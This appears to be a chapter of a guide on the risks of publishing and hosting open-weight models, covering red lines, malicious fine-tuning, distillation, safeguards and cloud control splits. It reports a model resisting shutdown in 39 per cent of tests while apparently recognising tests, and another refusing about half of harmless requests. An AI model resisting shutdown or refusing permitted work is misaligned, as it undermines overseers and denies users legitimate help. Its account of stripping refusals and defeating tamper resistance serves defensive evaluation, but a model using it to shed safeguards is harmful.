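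DeepSeek bases its red lines mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion, according to the Bulgarian news article *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* ("China, too, has become worried about safety", 2026). Two reviewers could therefore interpret the same results differently. A red line is easier to apply if it names a task, a kind of user and a success rate. For cyberattacks, the red line might be that the model, run by someone without specialist training, takes over a simulated company network from start to finish in one run out of ten.

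The choice of areas also limits what the tests can find. OpenAI tracked three (biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement) and did its harmful fine-tuning in the first two. Thinking Machines Lab also paid outside testers to examine how Inkling treats vulnerable users, for example in conversations about suicide or eating disorders. That area matters more to most deployers than biological weapons do, and DeepSeek doesn't name it among its four areas.

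### Testing the bare weights

DeepSeek's policy requires a test without guardrails in all four areas for every model whose weights the company intends to publish, according to Liu's (2026) report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*.

凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports that DeepSeek tests what a model can do, what it tends to do, and how well the mitigations work. DeepSeek treats a model that can deceive people differently from one that also tends to. The distinction is useful for assessing loss of control, where the danger comes from the model's own tendencies. In cyberattacks and biological misuse, the intent comes from the attacker, so a model's good behaviour in ordinary use offers little protection once its weights are public.

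Tendencies are also harder to measure than abilities. In October 2026 the Chinese evaluator 方寸躍遷, which grew out of Tsinghua University, published 34 tests of recent DeepSeek models. 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】機構：DeepSeek新模型安全表現改善，惟仍存失控越權風險* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017, when warned of an imminent shutdown, tried to disable the shutdown software in 39 per cent of tests. The rate was 2 per cent when the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. The model also often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it may behave worse outside tests than these figures suggest.

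The choice of test can determine the result of a refusal evaluation. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) and *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) report results on StrongREJECT, a set of plainly harmful requests, and FORTRESS, which pairs adversarially worded harmful requests with harmless ones. Higher scores are better in every column, and the score in the last column falls when a model refuses harmless requests.

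| Model | StrongREJECT | FORTRESS, adversarial | FORTRESS, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 98.6 | 78.0 | 95.9 |
| Inkling-Small | 98.4 | 71.6 | 96.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 99.5 | 54.1 | 98.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 98.5 | 71.3 | 90.0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 98.6 | 36.0 | 98.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 (closed) | 98.7 | 96.0 | 55.1 |

The six models score within about one point of each other on StrongREJECT but are 60 points apart on the adversarial requests. A developer who published only the StrongREJECT scores could present DeepSeek V4-Pro as the equal of Claude Fable 5. Claude's caution has a downside, since it handled barely half of the harmless requests properly (last column).

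These scores matter more to a host, who will run the model behind its own controls, than to the release decision.

### Testing again after harmful fine-tuning

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI point out that most safety evaluations of open models test the version the developer released, but a determined attacker will fine-tune it, either to get past refusals or to make it better at causing harm. The researchers therefore did this fine-tuning themselves first, in a procedure they call malicious fine-tuning.

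Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating a biological threat and trained the model on them by reinforcement learning, with access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, which require breaking into a system and retrieving a hidden piece of text. They then used OpenAI's dangerous-capability tests to evaluate the altered models alongside other open and closed models.

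The fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" danger level in both areas. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it was not far ahead of the best of them. These results were among OpenAI's reasons for releasing the weights.

Training a model on the harmful task, with tools, is a stronger test than only removing its refusals, because it shows how much more the model can learn as well as what it already knows. A safety margin that holds only under the weaker test may disappear a month after release. Thinking Machines Lab tested versions of its models with suppressed refusals and ran a separate fine-tuning study.

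OpenAI's engineers had more computing power and better training software than most attackers, so the test probably overstates what an ordinary criminal could do with gpt-oss in 2025. It gives less assurance about later years, when the weights will still be available and attackers will have better training methods and better tools to connect to the model. A worst-case result is an estimate based on the methods available at the time, so a developer should record which methods it used.

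A run of failures is also weaker evidence than it looks. If a fine-tuned model fails a task in all of $n$ independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

with 95 per cent confidence. Thirty failures leave room for a rate of nearly 10 per cent, which is enough for an attacker who can keep retrying. Evaluators should therefore report where in the task each attempt broke down. Thirty attempts that all fail at the first step give more assurance than thirty that fail at the last.

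Expense is a poor excuse for skipping such a test on an 8-billion-parameter student. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned a student of similar size to make it safer in under an hour on one processor, and training away its refusals takes about as much work. Training it on harmful tasks with tools takes more resources, mainly specialists' time. Both kinds of training produce a model more dangerous than the one the developer plans to publish, so the developer has to keep those weights under tighter security and delete them after testing.

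### Estimating what the release adds

Most open-weight models are released when similar ones are already available. Thinking Machines Lab made this central to its decision by asking whether Inkling and Inkling-Small would add material risk beyond existing open models. It concluded that they probably would not.

What a release adds depends on who could already do what. Suppose attacker $i$ can already run models of capability $b_i$ in some area, the new model has capability $c$ after harmful fine-tuning, and $h$ is the harm to expect from a given capability. The added risk is then

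$$\Delta R = \sum_i \left[h\left(\max(c, b_i)\right) - h(b_i)\right]$$

summed over the attackers who can run the new model. It is zero if all of them already have something as good.

The hardware a model needs affects how much risk its release adds. According to Thinking Machines Lab, the 4-bit version of Inkling needs four of NVIDIA's B300 data-centre processors, while the 4-bit version of Inkling-Small needs one. Many more people can run a distilled model that fits on a laptop. If it is the most capable model that people with only a laptop can run, it can add risk even if it is far less capable than the best open model. Its developer should compare it with other models that run on the same equipment, as well as with the largest ones. Thinking Machines Lab also considered whether Inkling's accessibility, ease of customisation and handling of images and sound would make harmful abilities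 easier to use.

The comparison has to treat the developer's model and its rivals the same way. If a developer fine-tunes only its own model for harm, it will overstate what its release adds, since an attacker could fine-tune the rivals too. If it tests its own model with refusals intact and the rivals without them, it will understate what its release adds, which is the more dangerous error.

A deeper objection to judging releases by added risk is that small additions accumulate. Ten developers could each publish a model slightly more capable than the last and correctly find that their own release added little, yet together they would have added a great deal. DeepSeek's levels allow this to happen. Once it publishes an L2 model that beats every open rival, that model becomes the reference, and a slightly weaker model from any later project counts as L1. Analysis against a red line guards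 against this drift because the line doesn't move when somebody else publishes, but according to news accounts of the policy, DeepSeek requires that analysis only from L2 upwards. Thinking Machines Lab accepts the general point and calls a finding that a model doesn't advance the dangerous frontier important but insufficient.

The decision should also weigh the benefits of release. Defenders can use an open model to find and fix flaws in their own software, and researchers can inspect it. But Thinking Machines Lab itself considers the net effect on security uncertain, because the same abilities would let attackers exploit large numbers of unpatched systems.

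### Choosing between release, staging, hosting and withholding

DeepSeek approves each channel separately. According to Exame, permission to offer a model through its website or API does not authorise publication of the weights. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, 凤凰网科技 reports.

Thinking Machines Lab lists monitored API access, fine-tuning on the developer's own servers and early access for vetted defenders as steps between full release and hosting. Its rule is to choose the most open option that the evidence supports and to use what it learns from each release to guide the next. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the lab published Inkling's weights on 15 July 2026 but only previewed Inkling-Small, holding back its weights for testing.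 The lab published Inkling-Small's weights on 30 July.

Two weeks of staged release can reveal an obvious fault, but that is little time to learn how attackers will use a model. A stage protects people only if the developer has decided beforehand which findings would stop the next stage.

The four outcomes can be tied to test results in this way:

| Result after harmful fine-tuning | Choice |
|---|---|
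| No better than other models that run on the same hardware, and well below every red line | Full release |
| Better than those models in some area, but with a clear margin below the line | Staged release, with conditions for stopping set in advance |
| Margin unclear or absent, though outside controls keep the hosted model below the line | Hosted access only |
| The hosted model also crosses the line | No release; remove the ability and test again |

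Hosting a model only partly restricts access to its abilities, because customers can distil a student from its answers, and the host's controls don't apply to that student. A developer that keeps a teacher's weights closed because of the teacher's abilities should therefore watch for customers who collect answers in bulk. It should also fully assess any student of that teacher before publishing it, because the student may have some of the same abilities.

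DeepSeek's policy gives the release decision to an ethics committee of at least seven people, drawn from management and from the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee can invite outside experts when it thinks this necessary. So most of its members work for the company that gains from a release, and the record of an L3 safety margin is internal. Liu doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety and commercial interests conflict.

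### What a student inherits from its teacher's assessment

Suppose a developer has assessed a large teacher and now wants to publish an 8-billion-parameter student. The developer could save time by treating the student as a small copy that the first approval already covers, instead of repeating the whole assessment. How far that works depends on what the assessment found.

If testing shows that the teacher can't do something dangerous, even after harmful fine-tuning, there are two reasons to expect even less dangerous capability from the student. The student learned from the teacher's text, which can't contain knowledge the teacher doesn't have. The student is also much smaller, and dangerous knowledge generally rises with size within a model family.

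But the student has a second source of ability, its starting model, which may have read material that the teacher never saw. Imagine a harmful task that requires both specialised facts and long reasoning. The teacher has the reasoning nine times in ten but the facts only one time in ten. The starting model has the facts seven times in ten but can sustain the reasoning only one time in ten. If the two requirements are independent, their success rates are

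$$0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.1 \times 0.7 = 0.07$$

Distillation might raise the rate at which the student reasons correctly to 0.6 and leave its factual accuracy at 0.7. Its success rate would then be $0.6 \times 0.7 = 0.42$, more than four times that of either parent. These numbers are invented, but nothing about distillation prevents such a result. Testing the two parents separately would miss it, so the developer has to test the student itself.

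This possibility applies to the models distilled from R1, which started from Alibaba and Meta models. The finding about the teacher is stronger evidence about a student whose starting model came from the same developer and training data as the teacher.

Size is also an imperfect guide to what a model can do. Inkling-Small has less than a third of Inkling's parameters, yet Thinking Machines reports that it fixed more software bugs on SWE-bench Verified (80.2 per cent against 77.6). It scored less than half as high on the factual questions of SimpleQA Verified (20.6 against 43.9). If those patterns hold for dangerous tasks, a finding about the larger model would be a safer guide to the smaller one's biological knowledge than to its ability to attack software.

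A finding that the teacher refuses harmful requests is no assurance that the student will. Students copy some of their teachers' habits, so a developer may reasonably expect some refusals to carry over, but whether they do depends on the training samples and the starting model. Axios reports that Inkling's final training phase used data from other open models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, so Kimi was in part its teacher. Yet Inkling scored 78.0 on the adversarial FORTRESS requests and Kimi K2.5 only 54.1. In this case the difference happened to favour the student. Even a perfect transfer of refusals would not help the release decision much.

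The other possible findings fall between these two:

| Finding about the teacher | Support for the 8B student | What still needs testing |
|---|---|---|
| Lacks the ability after harmful fine-tuning | Some | The starting model, and the student after the same fine-tuning |
| Scores low on the ability as released | Little | The same, since fine-tuning might have raised the teacher's score |
| Refuses harmful requests | None | The student's own refusals, for the sake of hosts and ordinary users |
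| Is safe behind the developer's filter | None | The student without any filter |
| Adds little to models already available | Little | The student against models that run on similar hardware |

If tests show that the teacher has a dangerous ability, the developer should search the distillation samples for hazardous content and assume the student may have the ability too until its own worst-case test is complete. The teacher's results alone don't show that the student has it.

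Few developers show how they handle this. The closest published example of a separate assessment is Inkling-Small, which has its own model card, outside testing and versions with suppressed refusals. Thinking Machines doesn't describe it as a student of Inkling, however. OpenAI released gpt-oss in two sizes and did its harmful fine-tuning on the larger one, which has 120 billion parameters. That is defensible when the developer trained both sizes the same way and the larger is better at everything relevant. Outside researchers did most of the safety testing on the R1 students, after the weights were public.

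### Filtering hazardous material from the training data

If a model never learned the dangerous facts, keeping them from users doesn't depend on refusals that someone could remove. A developer can try to keep a model from learning these facts by filtering its pre-training data. The developer uses a word list to flag documents that mention dangerous topics, runs a classifier on the flagged documents, and leaves out those that fail.

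O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested the method by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data. The filter targeted knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. The filtered models had much less of this knowledge and performed as well as the others on unrelated tasks. When the researchers tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on text about biological threats, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, over ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected by methods applied after pre-training could withstand.

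This is the best evidence so far for a safeguard that still works after the weights are published, and the models tested were about the size of an 8-billion-parameter student. But the tests measured knowledge, mostly through questions, and much of the difficulty of making a weapon is in the laboratory work. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, so a search tool or a folder of scientific papers can supply what the filter removed. This is one reason the web browser was important in OpenAI's biology test. OpenAI had filtered gpt-oss's training data for hazardous biological material, and testing without a browser would have overestimated the filter's protection.

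Filtering is harder for cyberattacks than for biology. Dangerous biological knowledge is fairly specialised, so a developer can leave out a body of virology papers without making the model worse at everyday work. Attacking a computer system draws on programming, networking and the ability to find faults in code, which are skills that customers want, and filtering them out would also leave the model unable to repair software. An attacker can also rebuild cyber skills easily, because a program can check whether a break-in worked, and reinforcement learning needs that kind of automatic check. Real biology experiments can't be checked as quickly. Thinking Machines Lab is studying whether filtering can reduce abilities that depend on specialised knowledge, and calls it an open research question.

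Alibaba and Tencent have nonetheless released advanced models with reduced offensive cyber capability, according to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*. Finding out whether the reduction lasts would require a test like OpenAI's, in which the models are trained on break-in exercises and their cyber capability is then measured again.

The developer of a distilled model can do less with filtering than the developer of its starting model could. Removing hazardous text from the distillation samples takes little effort and is worth doing, but it doesn't remove what the starting model learned in pre-training. If that knowledge is the problem, the practical remedy is to choose another starting model, since removing it would mean repeating pre-training.

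### Training a model to resist tampering

The alternative is to leave the knowledge in place and train the weights so that harmful fine-tuning fails. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, simulate attacks during training. At each step they fine-tune a copy of the model for harm, see how unsafe it becomes, and adjust the original so that the same attack would achieve less:

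$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{a}\left[L_{\text{safe}}\big(a(\theta)\big)\right] + \lambda\,L_{\text{useful}}(\theta)$$

Here $a(\theta)$ stands for the weights after simulated attack $a$. The first loss is high if the attacked model is dangerous, the second is high if the unattacked model has lost its ordinary abilities, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two losses. In the paper's tests, the safeguards withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning.

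The protection depends on how closely the real attack resembles the simulated ones. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) re-examined this method and a similar one. Small changes to the attack, such as shuffling the training examples or altering how the learning rate rises at the start, defeated both. An attacker can try such variations privately for as long as it takes. Tamper-resistant training may make casual misuse harder, but a developer shouldn't approve a release that would be unacceptable without it.

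The two approaches also fail differently. To teach a filtered model the missing material, a persistent attacker must find the data and pay to train on it. A tamper-resistant model still contains the knowledge, so once someone publishes one variation of the attack that works, anyone may be able to use it to recover that knowledge.

### How much developers publish

Outsiders can check a release decision only if the developer publishes its results, and most don't. An October 2026 count by the research firm SemiAnalysis covered 857 models from nine leading Chinese AI companies. Safety test results had been published for only 3.6 per cent of them, or about 31 models, according to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, which reports the figure second-hand.

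The percentage would be misleading as a measure of how many companies test anything, because it counts each model separately. The nine companies have 857 models, about 95 each on average, which probably include many sizes and variants of the same model. If a company tested one model in a family of ten and published the results, the other nine would still count as unpublished. That is a reasonable way to count distilled models, because results for one member of a family are weak evidence of what another will refuse.

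A company may have tested a model for severe risks without publishing the results. In September 2025, the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for 'frontier risks', source says* reported, from one unnamed source, that DeepSeek had run such tests internally. It also noted that Chinese companies did not announce such results. Unpublished tests don't help a deployer, who can't tell which version the company tested or whether the filters were on.

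DeepSeek has since published more. According to Cheng (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, it promises a model card with every release of a general-purpose model and a technical report where appropriate. It also commissioned the safety organisation Concordia AI (安远AI) to assess DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, and Concordia published its report on 25 November 2026. Commissioned evaluators depend on the developer they judge, though they may see more of the model. The group that ran the shutdown tests accepted no money, free computing or internal access from any developer, so it was independent but had to work from outside.

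Developers still disclose little about training data, though for student models this information matters as much as test scores. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* (December 2025) gave DeepSeek a score of zero for explaining how it acquires its data. Without that information, outsiders can't tell what a teacher or starting model is likely to know, which weakens the case for extending either model's safety assurance to the student.

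Someone who receives an 8-billion-parameter student should therefore check its model card for the exact starting model, the version of the teacher that wrote the training samples, and the number of refusals among those samples. The card should also give the student's own results in each risk area, as released and after harmful fine-tuning, and name the models used for comparison. If the card reports only the teacher's results, the student is untested, and whoever plans to host or deploy it has to run the missing tests or choose another model.

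## Dividing safety controls among developer, cloud platform and deployer

A developer that publishes weights gives up most of its control over how people use them. Whoever runs the computers and software that serve the model controls the filters, user accounts, rate limits and logs. That may be the developer, a cloud platform, a specialised hosting company or the deployer. Amazon's cloud, the best-documented case, offers customers a filter for DeepSeek's models, but they have to switch it on themselves. A deployer has to find out which controls it holds, because a control will be missing if each party expects another to supply it.

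### Why control splits once someone serves the weights

A request to a hosted model passes through several layers. The deployer's application adds its own instructions to the user's message and sends the text to the host. The host checks the deployer's account and passes the text to the serving software, which runs the model. The answer returns the same way. Each safety control requires something that only certain layers have. Filtering requires access to the text, per-user limits require a way to identify the user, and repairing the model requires access to its weights.

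The cloud platform and the deployer also see different kinds of misuse. Suppose an online shop with 50,000 customers runs its help desk on a cloud platform. The platform sees only the shop's account, so only the shop can tell when a single customer spends the night trying to trick the assistant. If an attacker instead sends three requests to each of twenty shops on the platform, each shop sees only three. The platform could notice all sixty, but it would have to recognise them by their content, since they arrive through twenty separate accounts.

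A developer that runs its own service can watch for both. For example, CBS News reports in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that Anthropic found accounts using its closed model Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, banned them and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. Partnership on AI (2024), a non-profit that publishes guidance for AI companies, says that providers of closed models can monitor and moderate use, and respond faster, because users go through the provider's own interface.

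Central control can also block legitimate work. CBS News also reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the safeguards on advanced closed models misclassified Hugging Face's investigation as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead. AWS (Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business) acknowledges that safety mechanisms in models and platforms can't distinguish malicious intent from a legitimate need, such as a police analyst's review of threats. Because the deployer knows the context, there is good reason to let it adjust the filter, but less reason to leave the filter off until the deployer turns it on.

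### Five ways to serve the same model

The simplest way to use an open-weight model is through the developer's own service, such as DeepSeek's website, where DeepSeek's filter screens the conversation. On a managed endpoint, a cloud platform runs the model and charges for each token, while the customer only sends prompts. A customer can also deploy a model from a cloud platform's catalogue onto dedicated machines, or import weight files it chooses. Independent inference companies such as Featherless specialise in running open models for others. Anyone with a suitable computer can also host the model themselves.

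The table shows who can exercise each control. It doesn't show who actually does.

| Control | Developer's service | Managed endpoint | Catalogue or import | Inference company | Self-hosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter inputs and outputs | Developer | Host, deployer | Deployer, perhaps with the host's tool | Host, deployer | Deployer |
| Identify users | Developer | Deployer; host knows only its customer | Deployer; host knows only its customer | Deployer; host knows only its customer | Deployer |
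| Limit rates | Developer | Host per customer, deployer per user | Host caps capacity, deployer limits users | Host per customer, deployer per user | Deployer |
| Log conversations | Developer | Deployer; host as its terms allow | Deployer; host as its terms allow | Deployer; host as its terms allow | Deployer |
| Detect abuse | Developer | Host across customers, deployer across users | Mainly deployer | Host across customers, deployer across users | Deployer |
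| Patch the weights | Developer | Host | Deployer | Host | Deployer |
| Withdraw the model | Developer | Host | Deployer; host can close the account | Host | Deployer, for its own copy |

A business that builds a product on the developer's service shares responsibility for the user-level controls in the first column, because the developer sees the business's account but not the people using the product.

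Importing a model gives the deployer the most control over how the model behaves. The deployer can upload, under any name, a distilled model whose refusals it has repaired or one whose refusals someone has removed. On a managed endpoint, the deployer must use the version the host offers, and the host can replace that version.

Self-hosting leaves every safety control to the deployer. That works well for a hospital that wants its assistant to be safe, but if the deployer wants to misuse the model, there are effectively no controls.

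The effect of publishing a model's weights is clearest in patching. Deployed open weights stay the same until the operator changes them. Entrepreneur's *Nvidia's Open Weight Letter Is More About AI Sovereignty Than Anything* (2026), an opinion article, presents this as an advantage because a supplier can't update the model overnight and force a company to repeat its tests. But safety fixes also don't reach the deployed model until the operator applies them.

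### How size selects the route

A model's weights must fit in memory before it can run at a useful speed. The memory they need is

$$\text{gigabytes} = \frac{\text{billions of parameters} \times \text{bits per parameter}}{8}$$

because there are eight bits in a byte. For DeepSeek's models this gives:

| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B student | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
| 32B student | 64 GB | 32 GB | 16 GB |
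| 70B student | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB |
| R1 | 1,342 GB | 671 GB | 336 GB |

The 16-bit figures are close to the storage requirements in AWS's instructions for the two distilled Llama models. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Deploy DeepSeek-R1 Distilled Llama models in Amazon Bedrock*, a repost of an AWS tutorial, specifies at least 17 gigabytes for the smaller model's files and 135 gigabytes for the larger one's.

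The weights are only part of what a running model needs. For each token in a conversation, the software also stores intermediate results so that it doesn't have to recompute them. In the 8-billion-parameter student, which has 32 layers and stores two sets of 8 × 128 numbers per layer at two bytes each, this comes to

$$2 \times 32 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 131{,}072 \text{ bytes per token}$$

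A conversation of 32,768 tokens takes 4.3 gigabytes of memory, slightly more than the 4-bit weights. One person can run the model on a laptop with 16 gigabytes. Ten simultaneous conversations of that length would need about 47 gigabytes, which requires a data-centre processor or several smaller ones.

R1 requires far more memory. AWS News Feed's *DeepSeek-R1 model now available in Amazon Bedrock Marketplace and Amazon SageMaker JumpStart* (2025) lists a machine with eight NVIDIA H200 processors, which have about 1,130 gigabytes of memory in total. Few organisations own such a machine, so most people will use R1 through a host.

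Renting can make sense for a small student as well. In early 2025, AWS charged $0.157 a minute to run an imported 8-billion-parameter Llama model, or nearly $6,800 for 30 days of continuous use. But AWS stopped the model after five idle minutes, so an assistant used two hours a day would cost roughly $565 a month. A company with steady traffic has more reason to buy its own hardware than one with occasional traffic.

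A host can apply controls only when people use the model through its service. These controls therefore cover less of the use of small distilled models, which anyone can run privately, than of large models. Small distilled models also tend to contain less dangerous knowledge, so this gap matters less than it would for R1. But R1 can also be run without a host's filters. Someone who rents a bare machine and installs R1 on it is self-hosting on rented hardware, and the cloud company does not handle the prompts.

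### How Amazon offered DeepSeek-R1

Within two weeks of R1's release, AWS offered four ways to run DeepSeek's models. AWS News Feed's *DeepSeek-R1 models now available on AWS* (2025) lists two catalogues (Bedrock Marketplace and SageMaker JumpStart), Bedrock Custom Model Import, and rented machines with Amazon's own AI chips. Bedrock is AWS's service for running language models, and SageMaker is its broader platform for machine learning.

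The full R1 was in the catalogues. Customers could import the 8- and 70-billion-parameter distilled models, because the import service then mainly supported Llama architectures. The customer downloaded the files from Hugging Face, uploaded them to its own AWS storage and started the import, which took 5 to 20 minutes for the smaller model. AWS advised customers to put a version number in each model's name, since each import creates a separate model. On 10 March 2025 AWS added a managed endpoint for R1. By then, according to Amazon, thousands of customers had deployed DeepSeek models through the import service.

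None of these routes filtered content unless the customer set up a filter. AWS sells one, Bedrock Guardrails, and "highly" recommended in January that customers add it, according to BigDATAwire's *DeepSeek-R1 models now available on AWS*. In March it "strongly" recommended it, according to Virtualization Review's *AWS First Cloud Giant to Offer DeepSeek-R1 as Fully Managed Serverless Model*. Encryption and access controls, by contrast, were available by default. AWS also scanned the software packages that contain models, and accepted weights only in Safetensors, a format that helps prevent a file from running hidden code. These measures protect the customer's data and AWS's machines but don't affect what the model writes.

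A buyer could easily have missed that the filter for catalogue copies of R1 at first worked only through a separate call, because AWS News Feed's summary of the catalogue listing mentions "built-in guardrails". AWS's own announcement, which survives as HKU SPACE AI Hub's *DeepSeek-R1 model now available in Amazon Bedrock Marketplace and Amazon SageMaker JumpStart*, describes the separate call. The customer's software had to send the text to the filter before or after calling the model, and act on the result.

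For imported students, the customer creates a guardrail and then names it in each request to the model. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Protect your DeepSeek model deployments with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, another reposted tutorial, gives the steps:

1. The filter checks the user's message against all the customer's rules at once.
2. If the message breaks a rule, the user receives a prepared refusal and the model never runs.
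3. Otherwise the model answers, and the filter checks the answer.
4. The filter blocks a bad answer, masks personal details in it, or passes it on unchanged.

The customer decides how strictly to filter hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and attempts to manipulate the model. It can also ban topics or words and check whether answers agree with a source document. The separate call also works for models outside AWS, so a company that hosts its own distilled model can still pay to use the filter.

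The filter runs only when a request names the guardrail, so a programmer who leaves the name out gets an ordinary answer and no warning. This mistake is easy to make in a product that calls the model from several places, such as the chat window, a nightly summary of complaints and a leftover test page. Deployers should route every request through one piece of code that always adds the guardrail. They should also check whether the filter reads the chain of thought as well as the answer.

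### What the cloud platforms' terms leave to the customer

AWS's terms leave most of the responsibility for a model's behaviour with the customer. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, as it stood in October 2026, makes customers responsible for what they and their users put into Bedrock and for what the models generate. AWS "may" use automated tools to detect violations. If the tools find one, AWS can e-mail the customer to ask for an explanation. It can suspend access if the customer breaks the rules or doesn't reply.

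AWS monitors some closed models more closely than open ones. It keeps all traffic to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, with limited exceptions, and its staff may review what a classifier flags. For OpenAI's closed models, it keeps only flagged traffic. It exempts the open-weight gpt-oss models, and its list of models with special retention includes none from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Meta. Customers who value privacy may prefer less retention, but it also means AWS commits to less scrutiny of the models whose safeguards are easiest to remove.

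These terms change quickly. In the June 2026 version of *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS ruled out human review and reserved the right to run its classifiers on third-party models and share the resulting statistics with their developers. The October version contains neither statement. According to AWS's *Data protection*, model developers have no access to the accounts in which AWS runs their models, so DeepSeek can't inspect Bedrock traffic to learn how people misuse R1 there.

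Here is how AWS divides the work for third-party open models, based on its documents from 2025 and 2026:

| Status | Control or duty |
|---|---|
| On by default | Encryption and access controls; incident response for the Bedrock service itself |
| At AWS's discretion | Automated abuse detection; suspension of accounts |
| Optional for the customer | Guardrails; safety evaluation of the model; monitoring of use |
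| Left to the customer | Inputs and outputs; what end users do; the model's licence; security of the customer's own application |

Under the AWS Customer Agreement, the customer is responsible for all activity under its account, whether or not it authorised the activity, unless AWS caused the problem by breaking the agreement. If a visitor uses a shop's assistant to write phishing e-mails, AWS will hold the shop responsible.

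The division of control also depends on who sells the model. According to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, on managed endpoints AWS sells Alibaba's Qwen models and classes them as third-party content subject to their own licences, while Anthropic sells the Claude models and can suspend a customer. Claude customers therefore have a contract with the developer, and Qwen customers have a contract with AWS and a licence from Alibaba. These terms do not apply to copies in Bedrock Marketplace, where the same model may come with a different agreement.

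Microsoft scans prominent models in its Azure catalogue for malware, backdoors and signs of tampering before customers deploy them. These scans can find a tampered file, but they don't establish that an untampered distilled model refuses harmful requests. VPN Central's *Microsoft says Azure AI Foundry scans high-visibility AI models for malware* (2026) notes that customers must ultimately rely on their own testing and deployment controls. Microsoft offers an automated tool that attacks the customer's system and measures how often the attacks succeed, but the customer has to run it.

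Amazon's division of labour isn't a standard that Google, Microsoft or an independent inference company has to follow. Before signing with any host, a deployer should get written answers to these questions:

- Does a content filter run if we do nothing, and does it cover the chain of thought?
- Who looks for abuse, how long do they keep our conversations, and will they tell us what they find?
- How much notice will we get before you change, quantise or withdraw the model?
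- Which of these answers apply to this model on this route, and which only to your other products?

### What the licences add

DeepSeek released R1 and its distilled models under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the material if they keep the copyright notice. The licence provides the material "as is", without warranty, and disclaims the authors' liability for what follows. It doesn't forbid any particular uses or promise updates. DeepSeek therefore has no technical or contractual means of stopping someone from misusing a downloaded distilled model. Whether the disclaimer would defeat an injured person's claim depends on statute.

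Meta's Llama 3.1 licence disclaims warranties too, but it requires users to follow an acceptable use policy, which rules out uses such as developing weapons. Meta can end the licence of any user who breaks the terms, and the user must then delete the model. DeepSeek gave up this legal means of withdrawing a model. It works only if Meta learns of the misuse and can find the user, so it is more likely to restrain an established company than an anonymous attacker.

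A careful deployer of the 8-billion-parameter student will comply with both licences, because the student's starting model came under the Llama 3.1 licence. The 7-billion-parameter student started from a Qwen model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use and modification if the user preserves the required notices. A company that doesn't want to follow Meta's policy could choose that student for this reason alone. Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026) warns that terms and restrictions vary widely among open models, and AWS makes its customers responsible for obeying the licences of the software they run.

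A hosted service can forbid uses that a model's licence allows. AWS (2025) applies its Responsible AI Policy to third-party models as well as its own, and forbids uses such as intentional deception, unlawful tracking and impersonation without consent. Someone who uses an MIT-licensed distilled model for any of these on Bedrock doesn't breach the licence but can lose their account. The host's restrictions on use are the easiest to enforce because the host can cut off the service.

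### What Microsoft and NVIDIA say falls to enterprises

In October 2026 Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance for companies that run open-weight models. In *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*, Scovetta (2026) announced it for Microsoft as a shared set of risk definitions, evaluations and controls. The guidance starts from the premise that closed models often come with the provider's guardrails and security monitoring, while open ones often come as files without these protections. A company that runs an open model itself may have to supply everything the provider would have handled.

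The two companies tie risk to the model, its use and the safeguards around it, not to open weights in themselves. They sort the risks into 30 types under five headings: cybersecurity, data protection, content, interaction between people and AI, and bias. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, they want a company to establish where its copy came from, ideally with a cryptographic signature, before it tests how the model behaves. An altered copy can have weaker safeguards and still perform ordinary tasks just as well.

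Testing before launch reduces problems but can't remove them all. Microsoft and NVIDIA therefore ask companies to keep watching for new variants of the model, changes in the repositories that distribute it, new ways of misusing it and newly reported flaws. Attackers read the same reports, so a company has to act on them promptly. Retraining may be too slow, so the guidance recommends input and output filters, access restrictions, rate limits and human oversight, all of which a company can change quickly.

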